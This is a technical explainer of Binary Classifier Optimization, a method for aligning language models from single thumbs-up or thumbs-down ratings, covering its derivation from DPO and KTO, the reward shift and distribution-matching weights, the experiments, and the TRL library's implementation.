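# Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO): aligning language models from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

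## Up to early 2024: learning from paired preferences and from single ratings

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) fine-tunes a language model on ratings of single responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, one response, and a label that marks the response as good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Jung, Han and colleagues at the Korean company Kakao introduced the method in April 2024 in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They published a substantially changed version in 2025 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

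BCO addresses a mismatch between the feedback that chatbots collect and the feedback that the usual training methods need. A user who clicks thumbs-down rates a single response. The two standard methods of early 2024, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), need two responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. Jung and colleagues describe generating the second response and reading both as labour-intensive. Ratings of single responses are cheaper to collect and accumulate faster, but the derivation of DPO relies on a cancellation that happens only when there are two responses to compare.

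### Policies, rewards and choices

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model being trained is called the policy and written π_θ(y|x), where θ denotes its adjustable weights.

Training on feedback usually starts from a model already trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reproduce example responses. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model, π_ref, to measure how far training moves the policy, the model being trained.

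*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF uses paired preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network learns from their choices to give each response a numerical score, the reward r(x,y). A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its responses earn high rewards.

Getting from choices to scores requires some assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers response y_1 to response y_2 at

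σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both does not change the prediction.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has a precise objective. The policy should maximise

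average of r(x,y) − β KL(π_θ || π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when policy and reference model agree and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and the number β > 0 sets how strict the penalty is.

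For a single prompt, this objective has an exact solution. Written out, the quantity to maximise is the sum over all responses of

π_θ(y|x) · (r(x,y) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]).

Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm. What remains to minimise is the sum of

π_θ(y|x) · log[π_θ(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator need not add up to one. Dividing them by their total repairs that. Call the total Z(x), the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), and define

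π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π_θ || π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. This formula is impractical to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

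Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is easy to compute from the probabilities that two models assign to one response. For a policy still in training, the same expression, r_θ(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. At the optimum, the true reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt.

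Now take a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of this choice depends on r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. Writing r_w and r_l for the two implicit rewards, the policy that best explains people's choices is the one that minimises the average of

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

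This is the DPO loss. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(r_l − r_w), so pairs where the rejected response has the higher reward count most. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the method through the same steps.

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Jung and colleagues count two networks in memory during DPO, compared with four during the last stage of RLHF. DPO also worked well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summary over the human one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. This percentage, called the win rate, is the most common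 measure in this literature.

### The term that one response cannot cancel

With a single rated response, there is no second reward to subtract, so β log Z(x) does not cancel. For example, suppose there are two prompts, each with only two possible responses, to which the reference model gives equal probability, and β is 1. The responses to the first prompt, which is easy, have true rewards of 3 and 1. The responses to the second, which is hard, have true rewards of −1 and −3.

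| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 |
| Chance that a person prefers the better response | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Best policy's probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Implicit rewards under that policy | 0.57 and −1.43 | 0.57 and −1.43 |
| β log Z(x) | 2.43 | −1.57 |

A rater who compares pairs gives the same information about both prompts, and the best policy is the same for both. A rater who clicks thumbs-up whenever the true reward is above zero approves both responses to the easy prompt and rejects both responses to the hard one. The implicit rewards cannot reproduce those clicks because they are identical in the two columns. Training also cannot raise the probability of both responses to the easy prompt, or lower both for the hard one, because the two probabilities sum to one.

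The missing term doesn't affect the choice of policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same best policy. But the term causes a problem when learning from single ratings, because a thumbs-up reflects both how good the response is for its prompt and how well responses to that prompt tend to turn out. Only the first helps decide what the model should write, so any method for single ratings has to account for the second.

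One way is to estimate Z(x). In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (February 2024), Chen, He and colleagues set up a classifier that predicts whether a single response came from the best policy or from the original model. Their implicit reward absorbs the prompt-only term, so the classifier's output is σ(r_θ(x,y)), and the loss consists of terms in log σ(r_θ) and log σ(−r_θ) for individual responses. This is close in form to BCO, but the weights on those terms depend on Z(x), which Chen and colleagues estimate from the scores of K ≥ 2 responses to the same prompt. A log of user clicks will seldom contain multiple scored responses to the same prompt.

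### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The first widely known method to learn from one rated response per prompt also appeared in February 2024. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, a theory in economics of how people value uncertain outcomes. The method's full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to the psychologists behind the theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive as gains or losses grow, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments with monetary gambles that the median person gives a loss 2.25 times as much weight as an equal gain.

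There was also experimental evidence that good-or-bad labels might suffice. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with a simplified, offline form of PPO that gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1. This method performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B, but it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

KTO assigns each rated response a value v and trains the policy to increase it. With the implicit reward r_θ as defined above,

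- for a thumbs-up response, v = λ_D σ(r_θ(x,y) − z_ref);
- for a thumbs-down response, v = λ_U σ(z_ref − r_θ(x,y)).

The loss is the average of λ_y − v, where λ_y is whichever of the two weights applies. (The KTO paper keeps β outside the reward and writes the reference point as z_0, so z_ref here equals β z_0.) The sigmoid keeps the S-shape of Tversky and Kahneman's formula, which it replaces because that formula caused numerical problems in training. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a response whose implicit reward is very far from z_ref has almost no effect on the model's parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against mislabelled examples but concede that it may also lead the policy to neglect hard ones, a concern that later critics emphasized.

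The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable responses, are both 1 by default. When one kind of label is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of examples. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Loss aversion, which motivated the method, would put more weight on the bad responses, but the recommended range gives the good ones equal or greater total weight because that scored better on most benchmarks. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the bad responses more weight. KTO mainly keeps the shape of the curve and the reference point from prospect theory.

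In principle the reference point is β times the KL divergence between policy and reference model, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. The idea is that a policy which raises the reward of good examples bluntly, by drifting away from the reference model in general, also raises z_ref and gains nothing. Computing the divergence would mean sampling fresh text from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO uses a shortcut:

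1. Take the m examples that the hardware processes together, a microbatch, and pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, the last prompt taking the first response. A question about tax law may end up with a soup recipe.
2. Compute the implicit reward of each mismatched pair and average the m results.
3. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.

All examples in the microbatch share the resulting estimate, and no gradient flows through it. The estimate uses mismatched responses because the original ones are in the data as a result of somebody finding them good or bad, so their implicit rewards tend to be extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too.

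None of this recovers β log Z(x), because the estimate is one number for a whole microbatch, while the missing term changes from prompt to prompt. Even the exact KL divergence would not help in the example above, since the easy and hard prompts have the same best policy and therefore the same divergence from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with the reference point held fixed, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt yield the same preferences but different values v. They offer this as a possible reason why KTO does better than DPO. It also means that ratings depend on a prompt-only part of the reward that does not affect the best policy.

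In their experiments, KTO nonetheless did as well as DPO or better on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Most of the data were ordinary preference pairs split in two, with the chosen response labelled good and the rejected one bad, a conversion they call naive. To get closer to real single ratings, they also trained Mistral-7B with KTO on the OpenAssistant dataset using only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate against the dataset's target responses was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a 90% interval of roughly ±3.6 points, so this is good evidence that KTO can match DPO with less data, but weak evidence that it is better. None of these experiments used clicks from a deployed chatbot.

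In another test directly relevant to BCO, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in the value function with its logarithm, which turns KTO's loss into −log σ(r_θ − z_ref) for good responses and −log σ(z_ref − r_θ) for bad ones. This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-class classifier, with z_ref as the boundary between the classes. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They took the drop as support for KTO's design. However, DPO, the standard method, scored 40.0% and 44.1% on these benchmarks, so the classifier loss roughly matched it while learning from a separate label for each response rather than from pairs.

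## April 2024: why training a classifier on single ratings also teaches preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues had tried a classifier loss and dropped it because it scored below KTO. Two months later, Jung and colleagues showed that this kind of loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same data, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

### The policy as a classifier

A classifier's logit is the number that it passes through the sigmoid σ to get a probability. In BCO the logit is the implicit reward r_θ(x,y), and σ(r_θ) is the predicted probability that the response is good. The target is 1 for a thumbs-up response and 0 for a thumbs-down response. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) loss is then

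- −log σ(r_θ(x,y)) for a thumbs-up response;
- −log(1 − σ(r_θ(x,y))), which equals −log σ(−r_θ(x,y)), for a thumbs-down response.

BCO has no separate classifier network. The prediction for a response can rise only if the policy becomes more likely to write it, so training the classifier means training the policy. Before training, the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, so every implicit reward is zero and every prediction is 0.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a reward of 1 means that the response has become about 22,000 times as probable. A response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) reaches this increase if each token becomes about 5% more probable.

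### Why the BCE loss is always larger

A chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt have implicit rewards r_w and r_l. If the classifier labels both correctly, r_w is above zero and r_l is below it, so the two are also in the right order. But rewards of −1 and −3 are in the right order too, even though the classifier would label both responses bad. Labelling both responses correctly is therefore harder than ranking them, and its loss is larger.

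The proof takes a few lines. Write a = r_w and b = −r_l, and note that −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). The BCE loss for the two responses together is

log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^(−b)) = log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b))] = log[1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)].

Since a + b = r_w − r_l, the DPO loss for the pair is

log[1 + e^(−(a+b))].

The two expressions differ only by e^(−a) + e^(−b), which is always positive. Jung and colleagues call this sum the error term.

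The argument so far uses pairs. But the BCE loss is the sum of a term that contains only the chosen response and a term that contains only the rejected response, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A developer can therefore average −log σ(r_θ) over a collection of thumbs-up responses, average −log σ(−r_θ) over a collection of thumbs-down responses, and add the results, without pairing the responses. The DPO loss does not split this way because both rewards are inside the same sigmoid. Averaging the terms separately assumes that both collections have the same mix of prompts, which will rarely be true of user feedback.

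Jung and colleagues presented the bound as an explanation of why learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals works, with KTO as the leading example. But the theorem covers only the logarithmic version of the loss, so it doesn't extend to KTO's own loss. With both weights at 1, KTO's loss is below 1 for any single response and therefore below 2 for a pair, while the DPO loss has no upper limit and is already 5.0 when the rejected response leads by 5.

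### Moving the boundary between good and bad

BCO moves the classifier's boundary from zero to a number δ, the reward shift, by subtracting δ from every implicit reward. The classifier's output becomes σ(r_θ − δ). The same proof works with a = r_w − δ and b = δ − r_l, because δ cancels in a + b. Every constant δ therefore gives an upper bound on the same DPO loss, though some bounds are tighter than others.

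The best δ for a single pair follows from the error term. The product of e^(−a) and e^(−b) is e^(−(r_w − r_l)), whatever δ is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which requires a = b, and so

δ = (r_w + r_l)/2.

The tightest boundary lies halfway between the two rewards. Carrying this algebra one step further gives the exact size of the gap. Let m = r_w − r_l be the margin and c the distance of δ from the midpoint. Then

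BCE loss − DPO loss = log(1 + cosh(c)/cosh(m/2)),

where cosh(t) = (e^t + e^(−t))/2 equals 1 at t = 0 and grows in both directions. A boundary in the wrong place widens the gap, and a larger margin narrows it.

DPO has little left to correct in the earlier pair, where r_w = −1 and r_l = −3. The table shows the loss for this pair and how strongly each method raises the chosen reward and lowers the rejected one, measured by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to each reward, with δ held fixed.

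| | DPO | BCE, δ = 0 | BCE, δ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.127 | 1.362 | 0.627 |
| Force raising the chosen reward | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Force lowering the rejected reward | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.269 |

With the boundary at zero, the classifier still counts the chosen response as bad, so training mostly raises that response's reward and barely lowers the rejected one's. With the boundary at −2, training raises one and lowers the other with equal strength, as DPO does. Shifting the boundary therefore changes what the model learns from the pair, as well as tightening the inequality.

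### Why good responses can have negative rewards

Training often doesn't give good responses positive rewards, so a boundary below zero can be useful. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without that stage, the rewards of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

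They trace the fall to an identity. Over responses that the reference model itself would write,

average of β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −β KL(π_ref || π_θ).

The average is therefore zero at the start and drops below zero as soon as the policy changes. Developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses, which trains the reference model to imitate them. If it imitates them well, the average on the left is roughly the average reward of the chosen responses, so that reward has to fall too. Probability then moves from the chosen responses to text outside the dataset.

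The drop in the probability of preferred responses, usually called likelihood displacement, may have other causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on a single pair makes the chosen response more probable, but that updates from many pairs interfere with each other when their responses are similar in meaning. Likelihood displacement can also do harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from the refusals, and the model could then comply.

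This affects a classifier with its boundary at zero. The function −log σ is convex, so the average loss on thumbs-up responses is at least −log σ of their average reward. If that average cannot exceed zero, the thumbs-up half of the plain BCE loss cannot fall below log 2, or 0.693, and it reaches that minimum only when the policy has not moved at all. That half of the loss holds the policy close to the reference model, and in measurements for the 2025 version of the paper, the policy did drift less with plain BCE than with DPO. In the 2024 version, Jung and colleagues expected the error term to shrink by itself during training, as chosen rewards rise and rejected rewards fall. That looks optimistic, because chosen rewards may never rise after SFT on the chosen responses.

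A negative δ relaxes this constraint, because a response with a reward of −1 can then count as good. But the shift probably has a drawback. The unshifted loss strongly pushes up the likelihood of chosen responses, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The shift weakens this effect, so BCO may have the same problem as DPO.

### Weak points of the argument

Even with the best δ, the bound is not especially tight. Every pair starts at zero margin, where the gap between the BCE and DPO losses is log 2, as large as the DPO loss itself. The gap shrinks as the margin grows, but the DPO loss shrinks faster. At a margin of 6, the DPO loss is 0.002 and the BCE loss is 0.097, so training with BCE keeps widening margins long after DPO has nearly stopped.

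A more basic problem is that lowering the BCE loss, which is an upper bound on the DPO loss, does not necessarily lower the DPO loss. Suppose that δ is 0 and an update moves the rewards in the example from −1 and −3 to 0.5 and −0.5. The BCE loss falls from 1.362 to 0.948, but the margin shrinks from 2 to 1 and the DPO loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313. In the 2025 version, Jung and colleagues list the gap between the two losses as a limitation that could affect how well a model generalises.

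Keeping δ at the midpoint of a pair's two rewards would prevent this failure for that pair. The BCE loss would then equal 2 log(1 + e^(−m/2)), which depends only on the margin m and falls exactly when the DPO loss falls. But single ratings don't come in pairs, so there is no midpoint to use. BCO instead uses one δ for all prompts, set halfway between the average reward of thumbs-up responses and that of thumbs-down responses. A moving average over recent training steps keeps it stable.

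Sharing one δ across pairs does more harm when their midpoints vary more widely. If one pair has rewards −1 and −3 and another has rewards 3 and 1, their midpoints are −2 and 2, the shared δ is 0, and each pair has a BCE loss of 1.362, the same as with no shift. Some variation is likely in practice because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses can have much larger totals than short ones.

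TRL, an open-source library for training language models after pretraining, implements BCO slightly differently from the paper's formula. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, describes δ as "the moving average of all implicit rewards". This matches the paper's δ when thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs are equally common. With ten thumbs-downs for each thumbs-up, and average rewards of −3 for thumbs-downs and −1 for thumbs-ups, the paper's δ would be −2, while the average of all rewards would be −2.82, close to the thumbs-down average.

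A shared δ also does not account for the prompt-only term, β log Z(x). To reproduce the clicks in the earlier example, the boundary would have to be at −β log Z(x), which is −2.43 for the easy prompt and 1.57 for the hard one, but BCO uses the same constant for both. If the two responses to the easy prompt get equal numbers of thumbs-ups, the loss for that prompt is lowest when they stay equally probable, so the model learns nothing about which is better. Training on a rater's comparisons of the same two responses would have moved their probabilities towards 0.88 and 0.12.

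The difficulty is milder when "good" means "better than another response to this prompt". Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) study this case for separate reward models in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They split each comparison into two unrelated examples, a winner and a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. Its logit estimates how often a response wins on average. A response with a higher true reward wins more often against the same opponents, so the logits preserve the ranking even though they differ from Bradley-Terry rewards. This is a second reason to expect classification to work, and it doesn't depend on a tight bound.

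In experiments that used an existing reward model to simulate human choices, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. This supports BCO indirectly, because a separate reward model can give high scores to every response to a prompt, whereas BCO's implicit reward comes from probabilities that must sum to one.

### The 2024 test on paired data

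Jung and colleagues tested the reward shift on data of this milder kind in the first version of the BCO paper. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons of chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a version of UltraFeedback with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Every prompt therefore appeared once among the good examples and once among the bad ones, which kept differences between prompts from affecting the result. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO, KTO, plain BCE or BCE with the reward shift. GPT-4 judged the responses, and they measured each method's gain in win rate over the SFT model.

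Plain BCE trailed DPO. Adding the shift clearly raised the win rate for both models on both datasets, and the shifted classifier beat DPO in two of the four cases: StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic-HH, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO. Jung and colleagues also tracked the error term during training and found it lower with the shift, as the theory predicts.

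The comparison between plain and shifted BCE is the most informative because the two methods differ only in δ and the improvement appeared in all four combinations. The ranking against DPO is less certain because the paper gives the results in a bar chart without exact figures, and all methods shared the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. Splitting pairs also produced equal numbers of good and bad labels, each relative to another response to the same prompt. A single δ is most likely to work under those conditions, which thumbs-up clicks from users do not provide.

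## April 2024 onward: correcting for differing prompts, and using ratings from real users

User ratings rarely meet the bound's requirement that thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples have the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that writes well but codes badly. Most of its thumbs-ups will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-downs from coding prompts. Training on those ratings mainly makes the model's existing answers to coding questions less likely, with few examples of good answers to make more likely instead.

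The first version of the BCO paper corrects for differing prompts with underlying distribution matching (UDM), which weights each thumbs-down example according to its prompt. The 2025 version drops UDM, but TRL still offers it.

### Deriving the weights

Let p⁺(x) be the share of thumbs-up examples that have prompt x, and p⁻(x) the share of thumbs-down examples that have it. For the bound to hold, the loss on thumbs-down responses should be an average over prompts drawn from p⁺, but the available examples come from p⁻. If L(x) is the average loss of the thumbs-down responses to prompt x, then

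sum of p⁺(x) L(x) = sum of p⁻(x) · [p⁺(x)/p⁻(x)] · L(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the thumbs-down examples in which each one has the weight w(x) = p⁺(x)/p⁻(x). Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. Thumbs-up examples keep a weight of 1. Together with the reward shift δ, this gives the full BCO loss of 2024:

- the average of −log σ(r_θ(x,y) − δ) over thumbs-up examples, plus
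- the average of −w(x) log σ(δ − r_θ(x,y)) over thumbs-down examples.

Counting prompts won't produce w(x), because users seldom type exactly the same prompt twice. Jung and colleagues instead train a second, much smaller classifier that sees only the prompt and predicts whether the rating was a thumbs-up. By Bayes' rule,

p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) = [P(up|x)/P(down|x)] · [P(down)/P(up)].

If the data contain equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the last factor is 1 and the weight equals the classifier's odds. A prompt that the classifier assigns to the thumbs-up set with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

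The classifier uses an embedding model with 137 million parameters to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, and logistic regression to turn those numbers into a probability. Jung and colleagues train only the regression, and they combine eight regressions fitted to different splits of the data.

### An example with writing and coding prompts

Suppose that 80% of thumbs-up prompts are about writing and 20% about coding, while for thumbs-down prompts the shares are 30% and 70%.

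| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Share of thumbs-down prompts | 30% | 70% |
| Weight on each thumbs-down example | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| Share of thumbs-downs after weighting | 80% | 20% |

The weighted thumbs-downs now have the same mix as the thumbs-ups, but their average is less precise because a few examples with large weights dominate it. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), 100 thumbs-downs with these weights carry about as much information as 46 with equal weights.

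It also makes each thumbs-down on code count for less than a third of what it did before, although coding is where this model most needs to improve. A developer could instead leave the thumbs-downs alone and multiply the thumbs-ups by p⁻(x)/p⁺(x), which is 0.375 for writing and 3.5 for coding. Both sets would then be 30% writing and 70% coding, and the bound would hold for that mix.

### Removing differences in approval rates

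UDM also helps with the prompt-only term, β log Z(x), which a single constant δ cannot reproduce. Consider a classifier that is free to assign any logit to any prompt and response. With UDM, its loss is lowest when the logit equals

log[p⁺(x,y) / (w(x) p⁻(x,y))] = log[p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x)],

where p⁺(y|x) is how often response y occurs among the thumbs-up responses to prompt x, and p⁻(y|x) is its frequency among the thumbs-down responses. This target compares responses to the same prompt. Without the weight, the target would also contain log[p⁺(x)/p⁻(x)], which is high for prompts where users approve of almost everything.

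The earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt shows how much this can matter. The true rewards were 3 and 1 for the responses to the easy prompt, and −1 and −3 for the responses to the hard one. Suppose raters click thumbs-up with probability σ(true reward) and all four responses are equally common in the data.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.27 and 0.05 |
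| Target logits without UDM | 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 |
| Weight on thumbs-downs | 5.32 | 0.19 |
| Target logits with UDM | 1.33 and −0.67 | 0.67 and −1.33 |

The difference between the two prompts shrinks from 4 to 0.66. The best policy has implicit rewards of 0.57 and −1.43 on both prompts, and the paper's formula gives δ = −0.43. Subtracting δ from the rewards gives logits of 1 and −1, which are within about 0.33 of every target. So UDM makes a single boundary workable here, even though UDM was designed for a different problem.

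This depends on a prompt classifier that can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. A small embedding model with logistic regression can probably separate writing prompts from coding prompts, but it is much less certain that it can tell an easy coding question from a hard one.

### Where the weights go wrong

Using the odds directly as weights assumes equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. If the model in the writing and coding example received three thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, a classifier fitted to all the data would give odds of 0.89 and 0.10, a third of the correct weights. The weighted thumbs-downs would still be 80% writing, but their half of the loss would have only a third of its intended influence. Multiplying the odds by three fixes this, as does fitting the classifier to equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs.

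The two sets of prompts must also overlap. If no answer about code ever earned a thumbs-up, the correct weight for coding prompts would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from complaints about code. If users never complained about writing, no weight could make up for the missing thumbs-downs. Both problems occur in the original version of the easy and hard example, where raters approve of every response with a reward above zero.

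The strongest assumption is that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down sets differ only in their prompts. Jung and colleagues treat each rated response as half of a pair whose other response is missing. For any prompt, the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs must come from the same population of pairs. This assumption fails if experts reject code that beginners would accept, or if most of the thumbs-ups date from an older version of the chatbot. Weights that depend only on the prompt can't correct for either problem.

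### The 2024 experiments

Jung and colleagues first tested UDM on data where they controlled the mismatch, using prompts from two parts of UltraFeedback, sharegpt and flan-v2-niv2. A share b of the training examples came from prompts that appeared with both a chosen and a rejected response. The rest were chosen responses from sharegpt and rejected responses from flan-v2-niv2. At b = 0.25, 87.5% of the thumbs-up prompts come from sharegpt and 87.5% of the thumbs-down prompts come from flan-v2-niv2, so the correct weights are 7 and 0.14.

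They trained StableLM-2-1.6B with KTO, with BCO, and with BCO without UDM, after SFT on a separate dataset. On flan prompts at b = 0.25, full BCO did better than the SFT model, while KTO and BCO without UDM did worse. This fits the theory, since the training data contained seven rejected flan responses for every chosen one. The sharegpt results fit less well, because UDM's advantage was most noticeable at high values of b, where the two sets already had similar prompts and UDM had less to correct.

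In a second set of experiments, Jung and colleagues simulated user ratings by labelling a single model's UltraFeedback responses thumbs-up if their helpfulness score was 5 and thumbs-down if it was lower. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this produced a natural mismatch because open-ended chat tasks had a balance of both labels, while FLAN and question-answering tasks had few thumbs-ups. They repeated this with responses from Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-2-70b-chat, and trained both StableLM and Mistral-7B on each of the three datasets. UDM raised the win rate in all six cases.

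They also measured each part of the method separately, using StableLM trained on the gpt-3.5-turbo ratings. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain BCE | 12.18% |
| BCE with reward shift | 13.75% |
| BCE with UDM | 14.84% |
| Both, with one prompt classifier | 14.60% |
| Both, with eight prompt classifiers | 16.16% |

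Jung and colleagues write that combining the two corrections greatly improves the win rate. The numbers show something closer to simple addition. The shift alone adds 1.57 points, UDM alone adds 2.66, and both together add 3.98. The number of prompt classifiers matters as much as the corrections do: with just one, adding UDM to the shifted loss gains only 0.85 points. (The paper's text gives 21.59% and 25.09% for the comparison between one classifier and eight, which contradicts its own table. The table's 16.16% also appears in the other ablation, so it is probably right.)

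These differences are small, and the paper reports no error bars. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 15% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The differences go in the same direction across six combinations of model and dataset, which is better evidence than any single figure. But no users took part in these experiments. GPT-4 produced the helpfulness scores in UltraFeedback and also judged the results, so the tests measure how well BCO trains models to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

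Two variations raise doubts about why UDM helps. The first version of the paper also tests the reversed weighting, with p⁻(x)/p⁺(x) on the thumbs-ups. This beat every other method on the Llama-2-7b-chat ratings, but did worse than BCO with no weighting on the gpt-3.5-turbo ratings. If matching the prompts were all that mattered, weighting in either direction should have helped.

The other variation weights each thumbs-down by the entropy of the prompt classifier's prediction, which is highest when the classifier gives both sets equal probability. This beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. But in the writing and coding example, the weights would be 0.59 for writing and 0.53 for coding, which would raise the share of writing prompts among the thumbs-downs only from 30% to 32%. Such weights barely match the prompts and mostly reduce the total influence of thumbs-downs. Some of UDM's benefit may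 come from a similar effect.

### BCO in the TRL library

Most developers who try BCO will probably use TRL's BCOTrainer. It takes a table with a prompt, a completion and a true-or-false label in each row. The same prompt can appear in several rows, and the data must include at least one good and one bad completion. Hugging Face sets β to 0.1 by default, as in the 2024 experiments. The default learning rate is now 5 × 10⁻⁷, down from the 5 × 10⁻⁵ listed in the 2024 Hugging Face documentation. Jung and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, so anyone who kept the old default trained with a learning rate 50 times as high as theirs.

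UDM is optional. A developer turns it on by supplying an embedding model and a function that converts prompts into embeddings. The trainer then fits the prompt classifier to a sample of prompts (1,024 by default). Hugging Face recommends UDM when the prompts in the two sets "differ a lot".

TRL also limits the weights, which the paper's formula does not. Its default settings, which developers can change, raise any weight below 0.5 to 0.5 and lower any weight above 10 to 10. The upper limit stops a few unusual prompts from dominating training, and the lower limit ensures that every thumbs-down still counts. But the lower limit changes the result even in ordinary cases. In the writing and coding example, the weight on coding rises from 0.29 to 0.5, and the weighted thumbs-downs become 70% writing and 30% coding instead of 80% and 20%. If the odds also came from data with three thumbs-downs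 per thumbs-up, without any rescaling, the weights would be 0.89 and 0.5, and the mix would be 43% writing and 57% coding, which would undo most of the correction.

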